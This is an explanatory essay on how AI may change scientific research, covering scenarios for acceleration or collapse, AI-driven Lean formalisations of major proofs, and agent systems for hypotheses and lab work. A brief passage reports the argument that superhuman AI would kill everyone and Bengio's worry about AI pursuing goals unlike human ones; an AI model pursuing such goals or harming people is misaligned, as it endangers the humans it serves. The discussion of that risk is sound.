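# Will AI speed up scientific discovery or stop it? Scenarios for how research practice changes

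## What it means for AI to speed up or stop science

Researchers have used artificial intelligence (AI) in science for about as long as it has existed. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, an AI program, proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of logic. From 1965 the builders of DENDRAL turned chemists' rules of thumb into a program that worked out molecular structures from laboratory measurements. In *Introductory Notes*, the Google research executive James Manyika (2026) traces the history from these programs to AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold's makers have released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and over 3.3 million scientists have used them.

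AlphaFold does one job inside projects that people run. The general-purpose models that spread after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 can take on many of the jobs in a project. In *Quo Vadis?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) describes research in which the scientist does little more than set the objective and then prompt and supervise the AI.

Forecasters disagree about how AI will affect science. Some expect a useful tool and little more, while others expect discovery at many times today's pace. Still others expect machine-written papers to overwhelm journals, laboratories to run without scientists, or research to end altogether. The disagreement is partly about how capable AI will become, but much of it comes from using the word "science" for several things that can move in different directions.

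### AI models, agents and Lean

The AI models in these forecasts are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. Training adjusts these settings automatically. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing and code, and then to solve problems and follow instructions. The finished model takes a request and writes an answer.

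An AI agent is such a model working in a loop with tools. Suppose a biologist asks for existing drugs that might treat a certain leukaemia. The agent splits the task into steps, carries out one, such as a literature search, adds the result to its working record and uses it to choose the next step. It may write and run code, or send instructions to laboratory robots, before it reports. Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, each use several agents that propose ideas and criticise one another's. Jedlička sees a difference of degree between an assistant, which waits for requests, and an agent, which works through a long task by itself.

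Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. It appeared in 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). The mathematician Mitchell Taylor uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics already proved in Lean (*Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026). Rewriting a proof in such a language is called formalisation. This produces a formal proof, which Thomas Hales defines as a proof with every step checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026).

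To prove in Lean that there are infinitely many primes, one first states that for every whole number n there is a prime p at least as large as n. For the proof, one multiplies all the numbers from 1 to n, adds 1, and takes the smallest prime factor of the result. That prime must be larger than n, because otherwise it would divide 1. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts the theorem only if each step follows from what came before.

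The kernel cannot check whether a theorem states what its author meant to prove. If the author typed "there is a prime p" and forgot about n, the kernel would still certify the theorem, which would be true but useless. So when AI has written the code, careful users run the four tests set out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). They confirm that the statement means what it should, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid.

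As of December 2026, AI has gone furthest in mathematics. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by leading users of the proof assistant Lean, calls it "remarkably good at proving theorems", with or without formalisation. In September AI solved a million-dollar problem about the equations that govern fluid motion, which Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, three of which were later invalidated by a sign error. In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Outside mathematics, agents review literature, propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data, but people still provide much of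 the direction. Jedlička reports systems that ran flawed experiments or presented old ideas as new. The chemist Derek Lowe objected that researchers had already investigated a leukaemia pathway that Co-Scientist put forward as a novel target.

### Three questions that forecasts run together

Does research output rise? Output is whatever one can count, such as papers, proofs and datasets.

Does scientific progress rise? Progress is growth in reliable, understood and usable knowledge, and output measures it only roughly.

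One question is whether people still do research. From here on, "human research" means research in which people choose the questions, do a substantial part of the work and understand the result.

Whether the Riemann proof counts as speeding up science depends on whether one looks at output, progress or human research. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper explaining it in ordinary language. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. Output had increased, whether one counts proofs or lines. Progress had also increased, because mathematicians could now rely on the theorem and use it, but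 their understanding had not. A person had chosen the problem, but nobody can have read the whole argument in a day, so the proof falls short of human research as defined above.

Other combinations are more ordinary. A hundred papers that repeat one another increase only output, so a good textbook may do more for understanding even though it counts as one publication.

### Five scenarios

Most forecasts about AI and science fit one of five scenarios, or several in sequence. The scenarios differ on the three questions.

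| Scenario | Research output | Scientific progress | Human research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a routine tool | Rises | Rises somewhat | Continues |
| Great acceleration | Rises greatly | Rises greatly | Continues, at least at first |
| Slowdown through overproduction | Rises greatly | Slows | Continues |
| Human research stops, machines continue | Rises | Continues, perhaps beyond human understanding | Ends |
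| All research stops | Ends | Ends | Ends |

A group of experts who met in 2023 to advise the European Commission mainly expected AI to become a routine tool. SAPEA's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) records their view that scientists in every field would use AI to test ideas and analyse data, while curiosity and creativity would remain human. The mathematician Taylor's practice in 2026 fits this description well. Taylor uses a subscription to a leading AI model to check papers in Lean, and publishes instructions so that colleagues can do the same. On this view, AI gives scientists better equipment, as statistics software and the electron microscope did, and science otherwise stays much the same.

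Advocates of great acceleration think this underrates what is coming. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist and cofounder of Anthropic, is among the best known. By Manyika's account, Amodei expects current model designs, once large enough, to master the causal mechanisms of biology by observing enough biological data. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, used to favour the same route but now argues that making models larger brings diminishing returns and that AI needs a new approach. The two disagree more about how to build such AI than about what it will be able to do. Their disagreement matters for predicting when it will arrive, because no one can schedule a new idea the way they can schedule the construction of a bigger computer.

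AI could slow science down if it multiplies the number of papers while the hours available for reviewing and reading them stay the same. Each paper would then get less scrutiny, and good work would be harder to find. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe a production-progress paradox, in which output grows exponentially but progress does not keep pace. Errors can also spread through AI. Jedlička describes "Bixonimania", an invented disease that appeared in preprints under the name of a made-up researcher. Several AI systems repeated it as fact, as did human researchers who relied on them.

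In one scenario, human research stops while AI continues to make discoveries. The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised this possibility in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). More recently, the Aeon essay *More-than-human science* describes an imagined science in which machines pursue questions that no human scientist had reason to ask. Jedlička points to a less dramatic route to the same outcome. If AI takes over the work of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, universities lose the apprenticeship through which scientists pass on judgement and unwritten know-how. Scientific productivity could then rise while openings for people disappear. Jedlička thinks institutions can prevent this by protecting early careers.

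A disaster could end all research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have argued that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, which would also end human research. If the AI then continued doing science, the outcome would belong one row higher in the table. Jedlička calls such risks speculative but grants that they shape the debate.

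People's decisions could also stop science, but actual proposals are much narrower. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, considers it risky to let AI pursue goals in the world, even scientific ones, until developers can make those goals match human ones. He proposes AI that explains and answers questions without acting. Governments may regulate AI, and AI companies may hold back their own models. Any of these steps would restrain one technology and leave most laboratories open. Decisions would stop all research only if societies banned far more than AI, or if scientists shelved one project after another because they believed better AI would soon finish the work faster.

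### Where the scenarios come from

The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss held that computer simulation raised few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys replied that simulation pushes people away from the centre of science. Humphreys distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which people deal with science carried out at least partly by machines, from an automated scenario, in which machines do all of it. In the hybrid scenario, methods still have to suit human minds as well as computers, a requirement that full automation removes.

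In the hybrid scenario, people must understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities, a problem Humphreys calls the anthropocentric predicament. The problem rests on the idea of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know all the elements of it that bear on whether to trust the result. It is essentially opaque if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements. An unexplained proof is opaque in the first sense when it appears, but whether it is essentially opaque depends on whether anyone can later explain it.

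Humphreys's two scenarios differ only in how much of science machines carry out. The paper gives no dates beyond a remark that the near term would be hybrid, and then sets the automated scenario aside, although Humphreys found it the more interesting of the two. It also doesn't cover how fast either kind of science would go, how many papers it would produce or who would pay for it. These omissions are reasonable for a philosophical distinction, but they mean that "automated" describes an end state without explaining how science might reach it.

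The European exercise was meant to inform policy. In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the European Commission, asked the Commission's chief scientific advisers how the EU could take up AI in science successfully and in good time. In response, 27 scientists, technologists and other experts spent two days in Brussels that October imagining research in 2035. They picked nine neglected topics, grouped them into five themes, traced the knock-on effects of changes in each, and presented the resulting worlds as covers of a popular science magazine. The organisers said they were not trying to predict the future.

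The results are hard to reconcile. Participants thought AI was unlikely to produce genuinely new ideas, such as new mathematical theorems, by 2035. They also foresaw a split between scientists who insist on explanations and "adopters" who test whatever an AI proposes and use it if it works. The adopters' approach might bring a boom in discovery and then make scientists as we now know them disappear. In one of the participants' stories, self-sufficient robots do all the science in 2035 and publish in AI journals, and a human committee tries any robot that commits plagiarism. SAPEA did not attribute opinions to individuals, but the contradictions probably reflect different people at different tables.

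The workshop participants varied their themes freely instead of choosing fixed uncertainties and combining them, so they never considered what would happen if AI improved faster or slower than they assumed. Their assumption about theorems proved wrong within three years. They worried that poor machine-made data would lower the quality of both research and AI, but they did not develop this into a scenario in which progress slows.

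The Association of Research Libraries and the Coalition for Networked Information (ARL/CNI, 2024) ran a more systematic exercise, which also looked ahead to 2035. They consulted more than 300 members, mostly in North America, and built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: whether society designs AI with foresight, and how far society adopts AI and adapts to it. In "Democratizing AI", people work closely with well-designed AI and almost anyone can contribute to research. In "Technocratic AI", technology companies concentrate on consumer products, so research changes little outside a few rich institutions. In "Divisive AI", society adopts AI hastily, with biased tools and bad data.

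The fourth scenario, "Autonomous AI", comes closest to ending human research, but people still work in teams with AI, and these teams advance quickly in many fields. Automatic proof verification helps replace peer review. There are fewer graduate students and postdocs than a decade earlier, partly because they have become more expensive while funding has stayed flat. AI still falls short of full artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed human ability across a wide range of tasks.

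ARL/CNI asked readers to judge the four worlds by plausibility, not probability, and to expect the future to combine parts of all four. That is a sensible instruction for librarians making plans. The scenarios leave out the end of all research, and none is devoted to a flood of papers that slows progress. A larger omission is that neither of the two axes covers the speed of AI progress. A university that prepared for "Autonomous AI" in 2035 would find no guidance on what to do if the AI arrived in 2026, before the university's hiring rules, journals and doctoral programmes had changed.

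## How AI is used for proofs, data analysis and experiment design

In the routine-tool scenario, researchers give one task to an AI model, check the result and go on with the project. Many already work this way. How much they gain depends on the task. In 2026 AI agents rewrote some of the longest proofs in mathematics so that a computer could check them, but an agent analysing a table of DNA data overlooked an important column.

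### From a statement to a checked proof

To prove in the proof assistant Lean that the sum of two odd numbers is even, someone first writes the claim as a formal statement: for all whole numbers a and b, if a is odd and b is odd, then a + b is even. Lean then displays the goal (a + b is even) and the available facts (a and b are odd). An AI model reads both and proposes a tactic, a command that turns the goal into something easier to prove. A useful tactic here writes a as 2m + 1 and b as 2k + 1. The sum becomes 2(m + k + 1), which is even, so no goals remain. If a tactic fails, Lean returns an error message and the model tries another. At the end, Lean's kernel checks the complete proof.

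Research-level proofs need more preparation. A person or a model drafts an argument in ordinary mathematical prose and breaks it into lemmas, the smaller results on which the theorem rests. A model then translates the lemmas into Lean, a step called autoformalisation. People still choose what to prove, and somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI for formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that a checked proof may still repeat known work or contribute little. Someone therefore has to search the literature and judge the result.

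Anthropic reports that when Claude looks for new theorems, it often writes partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it runs numerical simulations.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer found a gap that took Wiles a year to repair. The proof published in 1995 runs to 129 pages and relies on a great deal of earlier work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project to formalise a modern version, with funding from October 2024 to September 2029. For now, the project takes some deep results from the 1980s as given.

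In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, assuming only the axioms of mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument published by other mathematicians. They built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. People supplied the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional remarks about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", but no other mathematics or Lean code.

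The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform for shared formalisation projects. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform, describes its central idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent trying to prove statement A can split it into B and C and prove that A follows from them. Other agents can then work on B and C at the same time, and A counts as proved once both are proved. Because the platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, agents can use B before it has been proved.

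Splitting can lead agents to waste days trying to prove a false statement, so other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone started on its proof. On the ninth day they found and corrected a false statement, and less than three hours later they had proved the whole branch that depended on it. On the last day one agent missed a false lemma in review, but another caught it by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about in general terms.

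The agents were bad at estimating how long their own work would take. They estimated that one step would take "weeks", but an agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, partly because it had already written much of the necessary argument for something else.

Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, so after it marked the theorem as proved, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single Lean project. Next they ran two outside programs. One, comparator, confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the intended statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. The other, nanoda, a separately written kernel, also accepted the proof.

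The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hard to reuse. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Moving to a newer version of Lean required changing about a quarter of the proof files. Many of the famous results used along the way are also proved only in the special cases that Fermat's theorem needs. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the original papers, and found many results restricted in this way but established no mathematical error in the code or the papers.

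The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard thought the achievement revealed nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. That seems right, since mathematicians already believed the theorem. They gained evidence that AI could check other long proofs, including ones that nobody has yet read carefully.

Anthropic later repeated the exercise with a newer model, 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the agents finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes) as the earlier run, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they had a head start, because Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, and 47 lemmas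 already proved in the earlier run. Deciding how to divide a proof is a large part of formalising it, so comparing the two times does not reliably show how much the models improved.

### The classification of finite simple groups

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished an even larger formalisation, that of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry. For example, a cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, and doing one after another always gives one of the 24. These rotations form a group. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as a whole number breaks down into primes, and the classification lists all the finite simple groups. It contains several infinite families and 26 exceptions, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

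About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Mathematicians announced it as complete in 1983, although it still had a gap, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Closing the gap took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages.

Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. They gave the agents a plan that divided the proof into about a hundred milestones, and 虎嗅网 reports about 380 smaller tasks.

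| Formalisation | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August 2026 | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million | The goal and occasional priorities |
| Fermat, repeated with a newer model | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million | 60 statements and 47 lemmas from the first run |
| Finite simple groups, October 2026 | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million | A plan, and direction throughout |

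Unlike the Fermat project, this one found serious problems in the published record. Most of the errors were small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 larger departures that its team had to resolve. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results the classification depends on.

John Walter's published proof of that theorem dates from 1986. One step relied on a false closure claim, that certain constructions never lead outside a given class of groups. The group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements, is a counterexample. According to 虎嗅网, Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to repair the proof. They drew on a theory Solomon had developed in 1976 and proved a new theorem to fill the gap. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the original theorem is therefore true, even though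 its proof was wrong. Mathematicians had relied on the faulty proof for forty years without reaching a false result, but this was luck, and they could not have known that before the formalisation.

Fifteen people took six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a team centred on Tsinghua University whose AI system formalised that theorem and three others in about seven months. When the system found something doubtful, it stopped and passed the question to a person. In early September, team member Zhou Yuan still considered a complete formalisation of the classification a very long way off, but Axiom released one within eight weeks.

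In November Axiom formalised the Stacks Project, an online reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the 16 million lines of code as a single library, from which people and agents can import definitions and theorems into new proofs. The code links back to the original passages, which mathematicians already know.

### Why a computer check cannot settle what was meant

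As the prime-number example showed, Lean's kernel can accept a proof of a statement the author did not mean to make. A better kernel would not fix this, because the file does not contain the author's intended meaning.

How much this matters depends on the statement. The formal version of Fermat's theorem takes a few lines and mentions only whole numbers, powers and inequality, so a reader can inspect it in a minute. The narrow special cases inside the proof cannot weaken the theorem, because its statement doesn't mention them. The classification gives a reader much more to inspect, because the theorem is a list of groups, and if one of them were defined wrongly, the theorem would no longer be the one mathematicians know.

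A related problem can arise when a paper comes with Lean code. If the paper gives a flawed argument for a true theorem, an AI model asked to formalise the argument might replace the bad step with a good one or find another proof altogether. Lean would rightly accept the result, but the argument in the paper would still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that something like this happened with OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid motion, where they say the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If they are right, the formal theorem still stands, but anyone who wants to learn from the written proof cannot rely on the computer check.

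Bastounis and colleagues also prove that correctly resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop. No program can solve even the halting problem in general, so no program can perfectly translate all possible texts. Mathematicians can still agree on what a particular sentence means, as they did with Fermat's.

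People still have to read the papers. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code, and the three with the sign error did not, which is mildly encouraging for Lean. But in mid-November Xena noted that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on the supplied code.

The checker can also contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, another checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel an hour after they received a report of the bug. A few weeks later the security company Trail of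 Bits used another bug, since patched, to make Lean display a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct, as described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Such cases are a good reason to run more than one checker and keep them all up to date, but not to go back to trusting human referees alone, who missed the error in Walter's proof for four decades.

### Data analysis and the overlooked column

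For data analysis, a researcher gives an agent a file and a question, and ideally a description of what each column means. The agent looks at the column names and some rows, writes a program to clean and compare the data, and runs it. It then reads the output and decides what to try next. After many rounds, it returns charts, code and a written conclusion.

*AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026) reports that a molecular geneticist at Stanford University gave the AI system Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows to analyse. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two types of DNA region. After the geneticist pointed this out, it found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed before.

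Suppose a treatment raises activity by 10% in one type of region and lowers it by 10% in the other. The table holds equal numbers of both, and one column records the type. An analysis that pools all the rows finds an average change of zero. The program runs without errors and the arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion that the treatment had no effect is wrong. Only someone who knows why the column is there would think to split the data by it.

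Lean would have rejected an incomplete proof, but no comparable program can detect that a data analysis has left out a question. Researchers can rerun the code, or plant a known effect in artificial data and see whether the analysis recovers it. These tests catch programming mistakes but do little to catch a misunderstanding of what the data mean, so a specialist still has to check the analysis against the experiment. The Stanford case required both the geneticist, who supplied one piece of knowledge, and Kosmos, which searched 30 million rows. We cannot infer from one success how often such systems overlook something when no one corrects them.

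### Co-Scientist and the choice of hypotheses

Choosing what to test is harder to automate than analysing the results, because the evidence does not exist yet. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist starts from a research goal written by a scientist and divides the work among agents based on Google's Gemini model, as Thakur (2026) describes in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*. The agents propose, criticise, compare and refine hypotheses, and a supervising agent coordinates the process. They can search the web and scientific literature, consult databases of molecules and proteins, and use AlphaFold. Scientists then decide which hypotheses to test.

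*Nature* published a paper on Co-Scientist in May 2026. In one test, the system proposed existing medicines and other compounds as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Researchers tried selected candidates on four lines of leukaemia cells, which represent different subtypes of the disease. They also used one line of non-cancerous cells as a control, because a promising drug should not kill every cell. One compound, KIRA6, worked best against the KG-1a line, while two other lines were less sensitive to it.

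That is a useful first filter, and researchers can follow up on the uneven response. It is still far from a treatment, because cells in a dish have no liver, immune system or blood supply, and most problems with a drug arise in a whole body.

A separate study, published in *Advanced Science* in 2025, used small three-dimensional models of human liver tissue to assess how 25 drugs affect liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term injury. Thakur reports that Co-Scientist had recommended three drugs that act on the machinery regulating genes, and two of them significantly reduced the scarring. That is a good success rate, but with only three drugs, one more failure would have halved it.

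In the best-known test, from 2025, researchers at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how bacteria of different species exchange DNA. They had spent years finding the answer but had not yet published it, and Co-Scientist could use only public papers and data. After about two days, 张 reports, it produced an explanation that essentially matched theirs. Tiago Costa, one of the microbiologists, compared the effect to starting a 100-metre race at the 30-metre mark.

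One strength of the design is that the researchers knew the correct answer but it was not in the literature. The design also made the task easier than ordinary research, because the Imperial team had already found a problem worth solving, with an answer within reach, and could recognise the right explanation when they saw it. A team without the finished experiments would have had a plausible hypothesis and years of laboratory work still to do. The 70 metres left to run in Costa's comparison represent this remaining work.

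Co-Scientist has also suggested ideas that its users had not considered. Dewpoint Therapeutics was exploring ways to dissolve clumps of molecules inside cells. The system proposed chemically sticking the clumps together instead, which might stop the cell from reading the DNA of MYC, a gene involved in cancer. The researchers found the idea attractive, but that does not show that it works. When AI proposes something surprising, a specialist has to find out whether it is new, whether someone has already tried it, and whether it is worth an experiment. Derek Lowe drew on this kind of specialist knowledge when he objected to the supposedly novel leukaemia target.

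### Robin and the return of laboratory results

FutureHouse's Robin, which *Nature* also published in May 2026, goes further by using the results of one experiment to plan the next. Its main test concerned dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages the centre of the retina and impairs central vision.

The AI system Robin searched the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina take up and break down more debris. Researchers ran the initial experiments. Robin then suggested using RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is, on cells treated with Y-27632. This compound blocks enzymes involved in the clean-up. The treated cells showed increased activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that helps move fats out of cells.

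Robin then identified two further candidates, ripasudil and KL001. More sequencing showed that *ABCA1* activity also rose in cells treated with ripasudil. Thakur calls the gene a clue to how the treatment works, not proof. The same pattern with a second drug strengthens the clue, but a gene can become more active alongside an effect without causing it. To test whether *ABCA1* causes the benefit, researchers would have to block it and see whether the benefit disappears.

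People carried out the experiments and Robin worked from the data they produced, so "closing the loop" does not mean that Robin did the research alone. Its advantage was that it could move between reading, analysis and planning without a new team or software tool at each stage. Robots could also take over some of the handling, but that raises separate questions about the speed and cost of laboratory work.

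### From a written plan to the bench

Other systems help with the practical details of an experiment. In July 2026 researchers tested Biomni, from the company Phylo, on a common molecular biology task. They asked it to plan how to insert a short piece of DNA into a plasmid, a ring of DNA that scientists use to carry genetic information into cells.

Biomni chose the sequence to insert, worked out how to assemble the fragments, planned how to grow the bacteria, and included a test of whether the insertion had worked. Phylo's cofounder Yuanhao Qu regarded this as the complete process, although someone still had to carry it out. Ross King, a computational biologist at the University of Cambridge, however, told 张 that such plans often look complete but prove unreliable, just as an inexperienced cook can follow a soufflé recipe and still end up with a flat soufflé.

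Qu and King are judging different things. A computer can check whether DNA fragments fit together, because the sequence is text, but it cannot determine from that text whether the bacteria will grow, an ingredient has gone bad, or a tired student will skip a step. Experienced laboratory workers notice these problems as they work, and much of what they know never gets into a written method.

LabOS is designed to give the AI some of that information. Le Cong of Stanford, Mengdi Wang of Princeton and their colleagues developed it by combining several agents with smart glasses. The agents divide up a scientific question, search the literature, propose and challenge hypotheses, and design an experiment. A camera then follows what the experimenter does at the bench. The system gives instructions and warns the experimenter if the work departs from the plan, but the experimenter stays in control.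 A warning during the experiment is more useful than a correct diagnosis a week later, when the samples are already ruined. The developers have used LabOS to look for drug targets, find genes that help cells fuse, and modify stem cells.

### How many researchers use AI

The available figures mostly count publications and not people. AlphaFold's count of its users is an exception, but it covers only one specialised tool.

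Jedlička cites Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, which found that AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. Jedlička also reports that the number of papers mentioning AI in the *Nature* family of journals grew more than seventyfold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000 a year. A weakness of both figures is that they count a paper that criticises AI, or mentions it once in passing, the same as a paper that depends on it.

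*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined the use of AI as a research method in more than 227 million scholarly works from 1960 to 2024. A language model picked out the sentences in each abstract that describe the method and classified the method as AI or not, and people checked a sample of 911 abstracts by hand. The use of AI grew exponentially after 2015 in every broad area of science. "AI" here includes older techniques such as image classifiers, so most of the growth began well before chatbots. In many fields, papers that used AI were also more likely to be retracted, though that alone cannot show whether AI caused the errors.

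Researchers also use AI for the more everyday task of writing. Estimates from September 2024, based on changes in vocabulary characteristic of AI, suggest that it had helped write up to 22% of published work in computer science and up to about 9% in mathematics. These estimates are more than two years old, and the method misses AI-written text that has been edited well. Jedlička also lists literature searches, coding, data analysis, proofreading and criticism of drafts as common uses of AI assistants, but doesn't give figures for how many researchers use them for each. Asking a chatbot to fix a program leaves no trace in a paper's abstract, so publication counts probably miss much of the routine use.

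### Cheap checking and the tasks that work well

AI has been most dependable where wrong answers are easy to detect. Building the entire first Fermat proof from scratch takes just under six hours on a large computer, but checking one lemma takes far less, so an agent can fail repeatedly with almost no effect on anyone else. The check also lets agents build on one another's work without having to trust it. This made it possible to use 1,000 agents, most of which never had to read the others' work.

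Developers benefit as well, because they can use a proof checker during training to identify which of a model's attempts succeeded. Jiang and colleagues describe formal environments as a source of feedback for learning as well as a means of checking. Models that propose drugs have no comparably quick and reliable source of feedback.

Clear goals and digital material also help, but they are not enough. Kosmos had a digital file and could run any number of programs, but it had no test that would fail when it ignored the important column. Checks that are easy to run can also reward the wrong thing, as when the kernel accepted the Collatz "disproof" even though it proved nothing.

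When checking a proposal takes a specialist an afternoon or requires a month in the laboratory, more proposals mean more work for people. The economist Ajay Agrawal thinks asking the question is now the most valuable part of research. For a biologist with a long list of AI suggestions, choosing which ones to test may be just as valuable. Co-Scientist could suggest a hundred leukaemia drugs almost as easily as five, but someone would still have to grow the cells for each drug the laboratory tried.

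## Why science speeds up less than its separate tasks

If Co-Scientist saves a laboratory a month of reading, the project ends a month sooner, but the later steps take as long as before. Leukaemia cells, for example, grow at the same speed whether a person or an AI model chose the drug. Growing the cells is a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become.

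Forecasters who expect AI to greatly accelerate science and those who expect it to be only a useful tool mostly agree that it can do some research tasks many times faster. They disagree about how much of research consists of such tasks and whether AI can bypass the rest.

### The formula for total speed-up

Let s be the share of a project's time that AI can shorten, and let k be the factor by which AI shortens it. Suppose the project used to take one year. The part that AI leaves alone still takes 1 − s years, and the other part now takes s/k. The whole project therefore runs faster by a factor of

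1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out what a program gains when only some of it runs faster.

If a ten-year drug programme spends two years on work that AI can do ten times faster, such as searching the literature and designing molecules, AI would cut those two years to about ten weeks. The programme would still take 8.2 years, so it would run about 1.22 times as fast. Doing the same work instantly would save only about ten more weeks. The other eight years would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.25.

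In a proof project, by contrast, if AI can do 90% of the work ten times faster, then s = 0.9 and k = 10, and the project runs about 5.3 times as fast. Better AI would still help a lot, since raising k to 100 would increase the speed-up to about 9.2. With s at 0.9, the ceiling is 10.

In biomedicine, the share of a project's time that AI can speed up may be very small. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the geneticist Ran Blekhman supposes that literature review and hypothesis generation take up 5% of a project's time. Doing both a hundred times faster would then cut the total by less than 5%. Blekhman chose the 5% for illustration, and the true share will vary widely between laboratories.

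The formula gives the time one project takes, not the number of discoveries per year. Most drug programmes fail. Suppose one in ten produces a drug, and better molecules raise that to two in ten. The same spending then yields twice as many drugs, although each programme still takes more than eight years. A laboratory with enough money can also run programmes side by side. Neither change brings the first drug to patients much sooner, but both count as progress, and the more optimistic forecasts rely on them.

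### What a research budget can buy

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) analyzes research in terms of money instead of time. A laboratory that saves money on one task can spend more on another, so cheap AI helps even with tasks that AI cannot do.

Jones treats research as a large set of tasks and models progress as a kind of average of how much the laboratory gets done on each. How much progress speeds up depends on which kind of average is used. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one rises to a million, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean, which low values dominate, stays just below 2. Amdahl's law corresponds to the harmonic mean.

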